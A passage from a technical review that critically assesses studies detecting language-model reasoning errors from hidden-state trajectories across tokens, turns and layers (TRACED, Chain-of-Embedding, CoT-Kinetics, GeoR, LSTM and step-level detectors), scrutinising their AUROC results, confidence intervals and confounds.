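| Understanding Fables | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
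| GPQA | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| MATH | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Social IQA | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| TheoremQA | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

Here, curvature alone does clearly better than chance on all six benchmarks. For the other models, its score is sometimes close to chance, with a low of 0.55 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the fables. Displacement alone beats curvature alone in all 24 combinations, by 0.01 to 0.06. The claim that wrong reasoning advances less therefore has better support than the claim that it turns more.

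Still, adding curvature to displacement raises the AUROC every time, by 0.03 to 0.07. This is the best evidence that curvature adds information that displacement lacks, but it doesn't show that the gain comes from turning. Both features depend on step length, and two noisy measurements of the same quantity usually predict better together than either does alone.

The results don't seem to depend heavily on the eight chosen directions. When Jiang and colleagues left out the projection, the scores fell only slightly and still beat a baseline built from the model's token probabilities. This finding is arguably more persuasive than the main results, because leaving out the projection removes the stage at which the labels had the most influence. AUROC also varied by less than 0.03 between easy, medium and hard questions, which the researchers sorted by the number of steps in a reference solution.

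The precision of the scores is less clear. According to the appendix, each benchmark supplied 1,000 samples, 200 of them for testing. If the samples are individual solutions, half of them correct, a standard formula gives 95% confidence intervals of roughly ±0.05 to ±0.07 for scores like those in the table, but Jiang and colleagues report ±0.014 to ±0.025. Their intervals would make more sense if the 200 samples were questions with ten solutions each, but solutions to the same question tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of independent solutions.

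Some of the test sets may have been much smaller than 200. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking on GPQA, the AUROCs of the competing methods (0.54, 0.56, 0.58, 0.60 and so on) are all multiples of 0.02. AUROC is the share of correct-incorrect pairs that a method ranks in the right order, so a test set with only 50 pairs, for instance from ten correct and five incorrect solutions, would produce this pattern. TRACED's score of 0.705 is not a multiple of 0.02, so the inference is uncertain.

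It is also hard to explain why the average AUROC for DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B fell from 0.81 to about 0.74 when the researchers changed the share of correct solutions in the test set from 50% to 10% or 90%. The other models showed similar drops. The researchers attribute them to the classifier's assumption that correct and incorrect solutions are equally common. But changing that assumption would add the same constant to every solution's score, leaving the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged.

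The scores also pool different questions, so they could partly reflect how hard the questions are. Hard questions might produce slow, winding paths whether or not the model answers them correctly, and splitting by question would not remove this effect.

Even at face value, the scores show only a tendency, and many errors go undetected. When the threshold is set to pass 95% of correct solutions, the classifier also passes between 43% and 83% of incorrect ones, depending on the model and benchmark. As tested, it also judges a solution only after the model has finished writing it, because both features are averages over the complete solution. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim by Jiang and colleagues, in the plain-language summary on the conference's website, that the method can "instantly catch AI mistakes as they happen".

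### Hesitation loops

Jiang and colleagues also propose that the bends come from "hesitation loops", in which a failing model explores an idea, doubts it and returns to exploring. In their account, each switch between exploring and doubting bends the path, but the model makes no progress.

To test this, they use word lists to assign every token to one of three cognitive states. The "reflection" list includes "wait", "recheck" and "reconsider", the "exploration" list includes "but", "however" and "alternatively", and the "certainty" list includes "therefore", "so", "then" and "first". At each token, the researchers find the highest next-token score in each list, and the list with the highest score determines the state. The model doesn't have to write any of the listed words. Every token must be assigned one of the three states, so even the "12" in Ana's solution would count as reflection,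 exploration or certainty.

With these labels, correct and incorrect solutions differ as expected. Incorrect solutions go from exploration back to reflection 37% of the time, compared with 25% for correct ones. They fall back from certainty to reflection about 51% of the time, roughly twice the rate of correct ones. Correct solutions move from exploration to certainty with a probability of 0.16, compared with less than 0.05 for incorrect ones. Consistent with this, curvature rises most in the change from exploration to reflection, and displacement increases most in the change from exploration to certainty.

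This is suggestive, but the state labels and the geometry are not independent. The labels come from the vocabulary scores, and the weighting $G$ measures distance by changes in those same scores. When "wait" overtakes "but" as the favored word, the scores have changed, which tends to register as movement. Part of the link between cognitive states and geometry therefore follows from how the researchers calculated them. Labels from human readers who see only the text would make a better test. It would also be useful to know how well counting words like "wait" predicts errors, since counting needs no hidden states.

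The word "certainty" may also be too strong. "First" and "then" introduce steps in a procedure, and a model can set out a wrong procedure fluently. Reflection is often useful. One of the paper's examples of a hesitation loop includes the remark that a calculation "might double count the overlap", a concern that a careful student should raise. Correct solutions contain many such returns, as the 25% figure shows.

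Curvature can also be high when a model is not confused. Jiang and colleagues found that the curvature of correct answers fell within a narrow range in mathematics but had a long tail of high values in the social questions and fables. They conclude that a fixed threshold suitable for mathematics would wrongly reject valid answers to open-ended questions.

### The same pattern across conversation turns

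Liang and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in conversations. In their Math and Code tasks, the user reveals a problem piece by piece over several messages. In the Airline and Retail tasks, an agent helps a simulated customer and can look up or change records. They compared six of the twelve possible pairings of these tasks with three models, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used one hidden state per turn and did not use the correctness labels to choose directions.

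Their measure of bending is the update cosine, which they average over each episode. Their other measure, the variance slope, shows whether the states spread out as the conversation goes on. After each turn, they calculate the dispersion of all the states so far:

$$V(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{i=0}^{\lambda} |h_i - \bar{h}|^2$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average of the states $h_0$ to $h_\lambda$. The variance slope is the slope of the straight line that best fits these values. If the states were single numbers that advanced steadily through 0, 1, 2 and 3, the dispersion would go from 0.5 to 1 to 1.67, and the slope would be positive. For states that alternated between 0 and 2, it would fall from 2 to 1.33 and stay there, giving a negative slope.

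In all six pairings, successful episodes had a higher average cosine and a higher variance slope:

| Pairing | Difference in mean cosine, successful minus failed | About the same as a turn of | Difference in variance slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.047 | 2.7° | Significant |
| Code | 0.148 | 8.5° | Significant |
| Retail, Qwen3-14B | 0.030 | 1.7° | Significant |
| Retail, Qwen3-32B | 0.035 | 2.0° | Significant |
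| Airline, Qwen3-14B | 0.049 | 2.8° | Not significant (p = 0.30) |
| Airline, Qwen3-32B | 0.088 | 5.0° | Not significant (p = 0.057) |

(The conversion to degrees assumes turns of around 90 degrees.)

The consistency is some evidence of a real difference. If the sign of each cosine difference were a coin toss, all six would favor successful episodes one time in 64. But two of the tasks appear twice, and if results for the same task always have the same sign, only four are independent and the chance rises to one in 16.

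The differences are small in degrees, but whether they are too small to be useful depends on how much episodes vary. If the average cosine followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 among both successful and failed episodes, a difference of 0.148 would give an AUROC of 0.85, but a difference of 0.030 would give only 0.58. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the figures would be 0.70 and 0.54. In their text, Liang and colleagues report neither the spread nor the number of episodes for the cosine. They describe a significance test and report p-values for the variance slope, but none for the cosine. Without this information, it is hard to tell how much the two groups overlap or whether the smaller differences could be due to chance.

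Liang and colleagues describe the failures as "directional reversals", which may be too strong. In the Code task, where the gap between successful and failed episodes is widest, the mean cosine was 0.096 for the successful ones, so it must have been about −0.05 for the failed ones. These cosines correspond to turns of roughly 84 and 93 degrees, so on average both groups turned sideways, the failed episodes slightly more sharply.

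### What the agent was doing

The difference might also arise because agents take different actions in successful and failed episodes. Liang and colleagues divide the Airline and Retail episodes into overlapping chains of three actions. Each action is either reading a record, writing to one, responding to the customer or transferring the call to a human. In the Airline task, three responses in a row make up 23.6% of the chains in failed episodes and 9.1% in successful ones. Suppose such chains had an average cosine of −0.3 and all others −0.1, regardless of the outcome. The mix of actions alone would then produce a gap of about 0.03, as large as the smallest in the table.

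The researchers partly address this by comparing successful and failed episodes within the same kind of chain. The two groups hardly differ in chains that are mainly reading. They differ more in chains with more responding or more switching between actions, and most clearly in chains with three responses in a row. So the mix of actions probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But the cosine separates the groups much less well in Retail than in Airline, so its usefulness depends on the task as well as the action.

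The variance slope is harder to interpret. Over whole episodes, it separates success from failure least well in Airline, where neither difference is significant. Within action chains, however, it separates them better in Airline than in Retail. Both results could be true, for example if differences within chains cancel out over an episode, but the reversal is a reason to be cautious about claiming that failing agents generally contract into a narrow region.

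Liang and colleagues record each state at the end of the user's message, before the agent acts, so the trajectory reflects what the user says as well as how the model is reasoning. If an agent books the wrong flight, the customer will probably object, and the next message will take the conversation back to an earlier topic. A sharp turn at that point would be a consequence of the failure, and the customer's complaint would already be a fairly good sign that something had gone wrong.

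### How far the two studies agree

In both studies, failed cases have the less favorable value of each measure, across mathematics, science questions and customer service. This agreement at first seems more impressive because the studies differ in nearly every technical choice. One uses tokens at the final layer and the other uses turns at a middle layer, and only one uses correctness labels to help choose its directions.

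The studies' measures can disagree about the same path. Shorter steps alone could explain the higher extrinsic curvature that Jiang and colleagues found in wrong solutions, but step length does not determine the angles that Liang and colleagues measured. The variance slope is also not a substitute for net displacement. States that moved from 0 to 1 to −2 to 3 would have a high variance slope because they spread out more and more, even though every step after the first reversed direction.

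The theory of drift and noise doesn't reconcile the results either. It predicts an average cosine between 0 and 1, but most of the medians that Liang and colleagues found were negative, for both successful and failed episodes. Across conversation turns, the state seems to be pulled back toward where it was, or to undergo deviations that last only one turn, and the theory includes neither effect.

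Jiang and colleagues collected ten solutions per question, so a more direct test could compare correct and incorrect solutions to the same question and report turning angle, average step length and directness separately. If the incorrect solutions still turned more sharply, this would support the claim about bending, because neither question difficulty nor step length would explain the difference.

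## Scoring an answer from its trajectory across layers

Researchers tried to judge answers by how their hidden states change from layer to layer before anyone measured hesitation from token to token. This approach is practical because short and long answers give paths with the same number of steps, and a simple formula can turn each path into a score.

*Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to score an answer from its trajectory across layers, without labeled examples of right and wrong answers. The inspiration was the observation in psychology that people tend to make fewer mistakes when they deliberate than when they think quickly and intuitively. By analogy, a model's hidden states might take a different route through the layers when its answer is correct.

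### How Chain-of-Embedding works

The method first averages the hidden states of all the answer's tokens at each layer. If $z_l^t$ is the state of token $t$ after layer $l$, and the answer has $T$ tokens, then

$$h_l = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_l^t$$

Averaging the tokens' hidden states at each layer gives a single path for the whole answer. The averages contain no information about word order, so they cannot show where in the solution an error occurred. They can also hide movement, because if half the tokens move one way at some layer and half move the opposite way by the same amount, the average does not change.

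For each pair of neighboring layers, Wang and colleagues then compute a magnitude and an angle:

$$M_l = |h_{l+1} - h_l|, \qquad A_l = \arccos\left(\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+1}}{|h_l|\,|h_{l+1}|}\right)$$

The angle $A_l$ is between two states as seen from the origin, whereas a turning angle is between two updates. A state that moves in a straight line can therefore still have a large $A_l$ if it passes close to the origin.

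The simpler of their two scores, CoE-R, divides each quantity by its value between the first and last states, then subtracts the angles from the magnitudes. With $L$ layers,

$$\text{CoE-R} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\left(\frac{M_l}{|h_L - h_0|} - \frac{A_l}{A(h_0, h_L)}\right)$$

A higher score is supposed to mean that the answer is more likely correct. The magnitudes add up to the path's length, so the first part of the formula is one divided by the directness, apart from the factor $1/L$. The second part is the same quantity for the path after scaling every state to length 1. CoE-R is therefore higher for paths that wander a lot in the raw space but little in direction from the origin.

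Suppose a two-layer model takes the average state from (1, 0) through (2, 2) to (0, 1). The path is 3.16 times as long as the straight line between its ends, its turning angle is 143 degrees, and CoE-R is 1.08. Moving the middle state out to (4, 4) raises these values to 7.07, 164 degrees and 3.04, while the angles between successive states, measured from the origin, stay the same. So CoE-R can be higher for a path that turns more sharply and is less direct.

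The second score, CoE-C, treats each layer's magnitude and angle as the length and direction of an arrow in a plane, and takes the length of the average arrow:

$$\text{CoE-C} = \frac{1}{L}\left|\sum_{l=0}^{L-1} M_l\,e^{iA_l}\right|$$

Wang and colleagues designed CoE-C to be less sensitive to extreme values. It only partly matches CoE-R in how it rises and falls with the two features, although they state that the two scores behave the same way. CoE-C penalizes angles that vary between layers, not large angles as such, so adding 30 degrees to every angle rotates all the arrows together and leaves the score unchanged. It also omits the division by the distance between the ends, so bigger steps raise it directly.

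### Where the direction came from

Neither formula is fitted to labeled answers, and computing the scores takes milliseconds once the model has written its answer. But Wang and colleagues used labels to decide whether larger magnitudes and angles should raise or lower the scores. They compared correct and incorrect answers from one model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, on four benchmarks. Correct answers had larger magnitudes and smaller angles, so the formulas score answers with those properties higher. Choosing a threshold for flagging low-scoring answers also requires labeled answers.

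The larger magnitudes mean that correct answers had less direct paths through the layers, the opposite of the pattern in the studies of tokens and conversation turns. Both patterns can hold because a state could follow an indirect path through the layers at every token while the text advanced steadily.

Wang and colleagues say that the distributions of the two features for correct and incorrect answers "do not overlap". That is hard to reconcile with the AUROCs they report for the two scores on the same model, which were between 0.62 and 0.77. At those values, a large share of incorrect answers must have scored higher than some correct ones.

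### The original results

Wang and colleagues tested the scores on seven chat models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and six benchmarks in four domains. They compared them with ten other methods that need no labels. Some of these ask the model how confident it is, some sample several answers and check whether they agree, and some use the model's token probabilities. The average AUROCs were as follows:

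| Domain | CoE-R | CoE-C | Best of the ten other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Reasoning | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Knowledge | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Understanding | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

These were good results in 2024 for a method that uses no labels, but the method was less effective at catching errors. With a threshold that passes 95% of correct answers, CoE-C also passed 73% of incorrect ones in mathematics, on average, and 84% to 88% in the other domains.

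Magnitude and angle don't contribute equally to both scores. For Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B, magnitude alone came within 0.02 of CoE-C in every domain, which makes sense if the angles mostly shift together. For Llama3-8B, angle alone came within 0.01 of CoE-R.

On mathematics with Qwen1.5-7B, CoE-R had an AUROC of 0.38, which is worse than chance, while CoE-C had 0.77. Magnitude alone scored 0.75, so the angle term must have made CoE-R worse. Wang and colleagues treat this case as an anomaly and recommend CoE-C as the more stable score.

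### CoT-Kinetics: adding second-order change and entropy

Bi, Yan and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to reasoning models in *CoT-Kinetics*. They compare the state's movement through the layers to that of a particle in a force field, and compute an "energy" that is supposed to be higher when the reasoning is sound.

The energy is the sum of "semantic momentum" and "semantic curvature", minus the entropy of the model's output. Semantic momentum measures the change from one layer to the next, and semantic curvature measures the difference between two successive changes. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. An answer therefore scores well if its states change a lot across layers and the model is fairly sure of its words.

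Damirchi and colleagues call the second-order change acceleration. It increases when the trajectory bends or changes speed. CoT-Kinetics gives an answer a higher score for more acceleration, so bending across layers raises the score.

Like Chain-of-Embedding, the method averages over tokens, but it includes only the tokens of the chain of thought. On GSM8K, also including the final answer's tokens lowered the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07 for each of four models.

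On GSM8K, CoT-Kinetics had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.77 for the same four models and beat entropy by 0.05 to 0.08. Its advantage was much smaller on the other four benchmarks (CommonsenseQA, TheoremQA, MMLU and MMLU-Pro), from about zero to 0.03. For R1-LLaMA-8B on CommonsenseQA, for example, CoT-Kinetics scored 0.7471 and entropy 0.7468. CoT-Kinetics already uses entropy in its score, so the layer changes seem to add very little outside school mathematics.

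The researchers also tested combinations of the ingredients on R1-Qwen-7B:

| Ingredients | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Momentum | 0.744 |
| Curvature | 0.741 |
| Momentum and curvature | 0.752 |
| Momentum and entropy | 0.697 |
| Curvature and entropy | 0.701 |
| All three | 0.763 |

Momentum and curvature do about equally well on their own, and combining them gains less than 0.01 over momentum alone. They probably carry much the same information, since longer steps increase both. Adding entropy to either one lowers the score, but adding it to the two combined raises the score slightly. This may be because the two geometric terms together are larger than one, so the same entropy term has less weight against them. If so, the balance between geometry and entropy affects the result more than the curvature term does, and a balance that suits one model may not suit another.

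### GeoR: correcting for difficulty

Most of the same team later developed GeoR (Bi, Yan and colleagues, ICML 2026). Like their earlier method, GeoR combines first- and second-order changes across layers, but it also adjusts the result for how uncertain the model is about the question. The paper shares its main title, *The Geometry of Reasoning*, with a separate study by Zhou and colleagues.

The adjustment divides the layer change by cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the written tokens were according to the model. A token with a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.05 contributes 3.0. This is meant to keep the question's difficulty from distorting the score. Suppose an easy question typically produces a layer change of 10 and a hard one 14, whether or not the model gets them right. A score based on the raw change would favor answers to the hard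 question, which are more often wrong. Dividing by cross-entropies of 1.0 and 1.4 would give both questions a score of 10.

Bi and colleagues (2026) report that GeoR consistently beats the best existing methods on eight reasoning models and seven benchmarks, in AUROC and two other metrics. The geometry may not be responsible for this, because the score also includes cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is computed from the token probabilities, as entropy is, and entropy alone accounted for nearly all of CoT-Kinetics' performance on several benchmarks. A better test of the geometry is to compare the full score with cross-entropy alone on the same answers.

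GeoR and its predecessors all follow hidden states across layers. *CoRE* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2025) also uses magnitudes and angles without labels, but follows the hidden states from one reasoning step to the next. It uses these measurements to reduce overthinking, and reports that a 32-billion-parameter model reached 70.0% accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, 10 points above the original model.

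### Tests by competitors

Bi and colleagues (2025) partly replicated the results of Chain-of-Embedding when they compared it with their newer method, CoT-Kinetics. On GSM8K, the CoE-R version of Chain-of-Embedding beat all three measures based on token probabilities for each of seven reasoning models, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.74. This supports the original claim for school mathematics. There was less support for the claim about other domains, since both versions of Chain-of-Embedding did worse than entropy on CommonsenseQA, MMLU and MMLU-Pro for all four models tested.

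One result was clearly reversed: CoE-C had an AUROC of 0.36 for R1-LLaMA-70B on GSM8K, while CoE-R had 0.62. The reported error rates suggest that this model got about 70 questions wrong, enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. In the original study, CoE-R had failed while CoE-C still worked, so neither version is reliably safer.

Jiang and colleagues ran a broader comparison when they tested TRACED. In this table of AUROCs, the first number in each cell is for Chain-of-Embedding and the second for CoT-Kinetics:

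| Model | Fables | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | Social IQA | TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 0.59 / 0.72 | 0.50 / 0.55 | 0.57 / 0.62 | 0.62 / 0.68 | 0.65 / 0.67 | 0.61 / 0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.63 / 0.63 | 0.54 / 0.58 | 0.73 / 0.74 | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.55 / 0.53 | 0.38 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.33 | 0.54 / 0.44 | 0.62 / 0.62 | 0.48 / 0.58 |
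| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.53 / 0.57 | 0.68 / 0.47 | 0.62 / 0.68 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.75 / 0.71 | 0.66 / 0.44 |

Chain-of-Embedding averages 0.61 and CoT-Kinetics 0.57. Two of the 24 scores for Chain-of-Embedding are below 0.5, as are six of those for CoT-Kinetics.

A score with an AUROC well below 0.5 can still separate right answers from wrong ones if it is reversed. Reversing CoT-Kinetics' score for Qwen3-4B-Thinking on Social IQA would raise its AUROC from 0.31 to 0.69. The layer changes differed between right and wrong answers, but in the opposite direction from the one the formula assumes. The entropy term probably didn't cause this, because entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.67 in the expected direction for the same model and benchmark.

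Not every low value is a real reversal. Most of the scores that Jiang and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GPQA are multiples of 1/210, which is what a test set with 14 correct and 15 incorrect answers, or the reverse, would produce. With so few answers, Chain-of-Embedding's 0.38 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.17 to 0.59, which includes 0.5. The 0.31 is harder to attribute to chance, because even with only 100 answers, half of them correct, its interval would run from about 0.21 to 0.41.

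Both comparisons come from researchers promoting a competing method, who had less reason to get the best results from the older ones. Jiang and colleagues also don't specify which version of Chain-of-Embedding they used. Still, there is no sign of a consistent bias where the two comparisons overlap. For DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, CoT-Kinetics scored higher in its developers' test than in Jiang and colleagues' test on GSM8K (0.68 versus 0.62), but lower on TheoremQA (0.61 versus 0.67).

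A more serious problem is that TRACED, which did better than Chain-of-Embedding and CoT-Kinetics in all 24 cases, uses labeled answers to learn how correct and incorrect paths differ. It can therefore adapt if the direction of that difference changes, while the other two methods cannot. On Social IQA with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, most of TRACED's lead over CoT-Kinetics (0.72 against 0.31) would disappear if CoT-Kinetics's scores were reversed.

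Knowing when to reverse a score requires labeled answers from the same model and task, but the main advantage of these methods is that they need no labels. Researchers who have labels can also train a classifier to find the useful directions. For example, *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) trains a detector on the updates between layers.

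## The view that single measures are too poor to detect failure

Labeled answers can show whether a high value of some measure is a good or bad sign, but the measure may still be too crude to be useful. Damirchi and colleagues came to this conclusion in a study published at ACL in July 2026. They tested six simple measures of trajectories across layers, found none of them reliable, and replaced them with a small neural network that reads the whole trajectory. Researchers at the same institute in Adelaide then argued that the network didn't account for where each movement starts.

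### Six measures against the model's own choice

Damirchi and colleagues test the measures on multiple-choice questions. The model reads each question with one candidate answer attached at a time, and they calculate the measures from the updates of every token at every layer. A fixed rule then picks a candidate, such as the one with the largest average update. They compare the rule's accuracy with that of random guessing and that of the model's own choice, the candidate with the highest length-adjusted probability.

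Velocity is the length of an update, acceleration is the change in length from one update to the next, jerk is the change in acceleration, and arc length is the total length of the path. The other two measures, the update cosine and kinematic curvature, are the only ones that respond to turning. Acceleration here compares only the lengths of updates, so it is zero for a path that turns a right angle at constant speed.

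On Llama-3.1-8B, velocity did best and beat the model's own choice on some of the four benchmarks, but no measure matched the model consistently. The researchers report the scores for curvature only as bars in a chart. Results on Qwen2.5-14B were less consistent, and on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the measures did no better than guessing. The researchers write in the main text that no measure came close to Qwen's own accuracy, but in the appendix that velocity exceeded it on some datasets.

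The negative result is somewhat more convincing because the test conditions favored the measures. The researchers knew the right answers when they looked for rules, and their chart for Qwen shows the best results from several sets of rules. Using only the answer's tokens, using only the last token, and averaging over tokens each made the results worse.

A single measure computed over the whole text could miss a local bend. With 32 layers and 40 tokens, there are about 1,240 turning angles along the tokens' paths through the layers. If one token's path turned 20 degrees more sharply at every layer, the average across all tokens would rise by only half a degree.

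Damirchi and colleagues have a different explanation, which is that a single number such as velocity discards the direction of movement. Suppose a model's hidden state has two numbers, and the model adds to the first when an answer fits the question and subtracts from it when the answer doesn't. The path for a good answer might go from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (2, 0), and for a bad answer from (0, 0) to (−1, 0) to (−2, 0). Both paths have the same length and neither turns, so all six measures are identical. The same happens in thousands of dimensions, because rotating an entire path changes none of its lengths or turning angles.

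The six measures fail to separate these two paths because they don't depend on where each path is heading in the model's own coordinates, not because one number is too few. A linear probe also reduces a hidden state to one number, but it would separate the paths because its output depends on direction.

### A network that reads every update

Damirchi and colleagues instead use an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory. The sequence joins the layer paths of all the tokens. After the last item, a final layer turns the memory into a probability that the candidate is correct. The network has 4.76 million parameters, 0.06% as many as the model it reads, and is trained on labeled questions.

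The researchers trained the network on one benchmark at a time and tested it on the others. For Llama-3.1-8B, its average accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks was higher than a linear probe's for all eight training sets, by 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points. After training on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the network averaged 79.3% and the probe 70.5%. The network also transferred better than LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of weights added to the language model, in one comparison that used ARC-Easy as the training set. It scored 95.0% on StoryCloze, which involves choosing the ending of a short story, compared with 83.8% for the fine-tuned model, but was slightly worse on yes-or-no questions.

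Some of the researchers' other claims are too strong. They write that the network loses to the probe only marginally, but after training on CommonsenseQA, the network scored 59.5% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday plausibility, while the probe scored 73.5%. They also write that the network consistently outperforms the language model when the model is given worked examples. The model averaged 75.7% with those examples, and the network exceeded this for only three of the eight training sets.

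It is hard to explain why the network scored higher on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, after training on ARC-Challenge (96.9%) than after training on BoolQ itself (85.1%). A gap this large is a reason to check the data for some accidental feature, even though transfer may sometimes work surprisingly well.

Damirchi and colleagues also tested whether the approach could detect toxic language. They trained on RealToxicityPrompts, where offensive words often signal toxicity, and tested on ToxiGen, which contains implicit hate speech. On Llama-3.1-8B, the network scored 84.2% with updates and 82.0% with the hidden states themselves, while the probe scored 79.6%. They conclude that updates are less tied to particular words. However, updates outscored states by at most 2.2 points across four models, and states did better on Qwen2.5-14B.

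They ran the same comparison for reasoning. With ARC-Challenge as the training set, the hidden states transferred better than the updates (83.6% against 79.3%). With ARC-Easy the two were about equal, and with OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, the updates transferred better (76.8% against 69.9%). So whether subtracting one state from the next helps or hurts transfer depends on the training data.

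### Adding back the position

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* notes that the same update can mean different things depending on the state the model was in, which the update does not include. In the paper's test on ARC-Challenge, a linear probe on one middle layer chose the right answer 68.6% of the time, compared with 62.2% for a network that read only updates.

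In principle, very little is missing. Adding up a token's updates from the first layer onward gives

$$(h_1 - h_0) + (h_2 - h_1) + \dots + (h_l - h_{l-1}) = h_l - h_0$$

A network that reads all the updates could therefore work out the state at any layer, except for the contribution of the starting vector $h_0$. The comparison shows that this network did not extract the useful information about position, even though most of it was in the input.

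A detector given the hidden states directly might memorize which wordings tend to be correct, so the researchers avoided this. To test for the problem, they tried to predict the wording of the correct answer, expressed as a list of numbers, from what each detector uses. The state of the last token explained 8.6% of the variation in wording and the average state over the answer explained 19.1%, while the figure for the update network was 0.7%.

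This comparison is somewhat unfair, though. The raw state has 4,096 numbers and no training for the task, while the update network's output is a 256-number summary trained to be useful for judging correctness. Training and compression would probably remove much of the information about wording even if the network's inputs were states instead of updates. Applying the same test to a network of the same size trained on states would show how much the subtraction itself contributes.

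The new detector combines three readers. The motion reader is the LSTM from the first study, unchanged. The other two take the hidden states at six layers from the middle and later parts of the model and scale each state to length 1. The region reader compresses the states of the answer's last token and replaces the result with the nearest of 128 stored patterns, so it cannot distinguish between answers assigned to the same pattern. The direction reader keeps more detail and covers the whole answer. Its "direction" is where a state points from the origin, not the direction in which the path is moving.

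A small network then combines the three outputs into one score. This table gives the average accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks in both studies, all for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training set | Probe, first study | Updates, first study | Probe, second study | Updates, second study | Three readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 70.5 | 79.3 | 64.1 | 63.2 | 75.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.0 | 76.3 | 64.0 | 67.0 | 73.9 |
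| OpenBookQA | 65.1 | 76.8 | 56.0 | 60.8 | 70.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8 | 69.6 | 58.1 | 65.7 | 72.7 |
| Social IQA | 59.2 | 64.9 | 55.3 | 62.6 | 72.0 |
| HellaSwag | 62.6 | 68.9 | 45.6 | 58.2 | 66.7 |

The studies used somewhat different sets of benchmarks, so their averages can be compared only within each study. Adding the two position readers improved transfer by 7 to 12 points over using updates alone. A larger network doesn't explain the gain, because when the researchers widened the motion reader to 25.7 million parameters, it still did about 10 points worse than the full detector, which has 5.1 million.

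The second study is also a partial replication of the first. Updates still transferred better than the probe for five of the six training sets. But after training on ARC-Challenge, the update network's accuracy on new ARC-Challenge questions was 62.2%, compared with 82.2% in the first study. For the other five training sets, the corresponding accuracies differed by only 0.4 to 5.2 points. The first study chose network sizes and learning rates separately for each training set, while the second used one recipe throughout, which may account for some of the large drop on ARC-Challenge.

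The advantage of updates over the probe also depends on the model. Across three training sets, it was 2.7 points for Llama-3.1-8B, about zero for Qwen2.5-14B, and −2.5 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The full detector did best on all three models.

One version of the detector was trained so that each reader produces its own score. On ARC-Challenge, the motion reader alone was right 59.4% of the time, the region reader 64.7%, the direction reader 73.2%, and all three together 75.1%. On Story Cloze, the corresponding figures were 81.6%, 90.5%, 94.8% and 96.1%. On both datasets, the direction reader does nearly as well as the full detector, although it receives only positions. (It could pick up some coarse movement from differences between its six layers.) Motion matters more on VitaminC, a set of claims to check against evidence, where the motion reader was the best single reader at 60.3% and the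 combination reached 65.0%.

The model's own probabilities sometimes work better than the three-reader detector. On reasoning questions they averaged 55.1%, while the detector averaged 73.1%. But on the three parts of FACTOR, a group of tests in which each wrong option changes one fact in a correct passage, choosing the most probable option was right 57.9%, 72.3% and 74.6% of the time, and the detector was right only 51.9%, 58.2% and 69.5% of the time. Checking the model's own probabilities also requires no labels and no access to hidden states.

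### Finding the first wrong step

Choosing between complete answers does not show where an error occurred. GeoReason, the method in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, follows the final-layer state from one reasoning step to the next to find the first wrong step. It has two parts, a teacher and a student.

The teacher uses labels marking which steps are correct. For each solution, it averages the states of the correct steps and measures every step relative to that average. It then keeps 16 directions in which first errors stand out from correct steps and calculates seven kinds of features: the step's position, two versions of its distance from the center, the length of the latest update, the change from the previous update, recent movement over three steps, and the update cosine. A small network uses these features to estimate the probability that the step is wrong.

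The teacher is unusable in practice because it needs the labels of the solution it is evaluating. The student is a bidirectional LSTM that takes the raw states of all the steps as input and is trained on both the labels and the teacher's probabilities. Once trained, it needs only the states, and it picks the first step whose score crosses a threshold.

The percentages of solutions for which each method got the location right were as follows:

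| Method | ProcessBench | PRM800K | HaluEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 68.7 | 88.4 | 68.7 | 93.2 |
| Student | 34.4 | 92.9 | 78.6 | 96.8 |
| Token entropy | 46.3 | 43.8 | 42.3 | 68.5 |
| Linear probe | 24.4 | 68.8 | 68.7 | 89.3 |

ProcessBench and PRM800K contain mathematical solutions, while HaluEval and TruthfulQA test for false statements. The student did worse than entropy on ProcessBench but much better on the other three.

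The researchers describe the teacher as an upper bound on the signal in the hidden states, but the student beat it on three of the four benchmarks. There is a bigger problem. The teacher's center is the average of the correct steps, so each correct step pulls the center toward itself and wrong steps do not. Suppose the states were pure noise, independent of one another and of whether the steps were right. With $n$ correct steps in a solution, the average squared distances from the center would have the ratio

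$$\frac{\text{wrong steps}}{\text{correct steps}} = \frac{1 + 1/n}{1 - 1/n} = \frac{n+1}{n-1}$$

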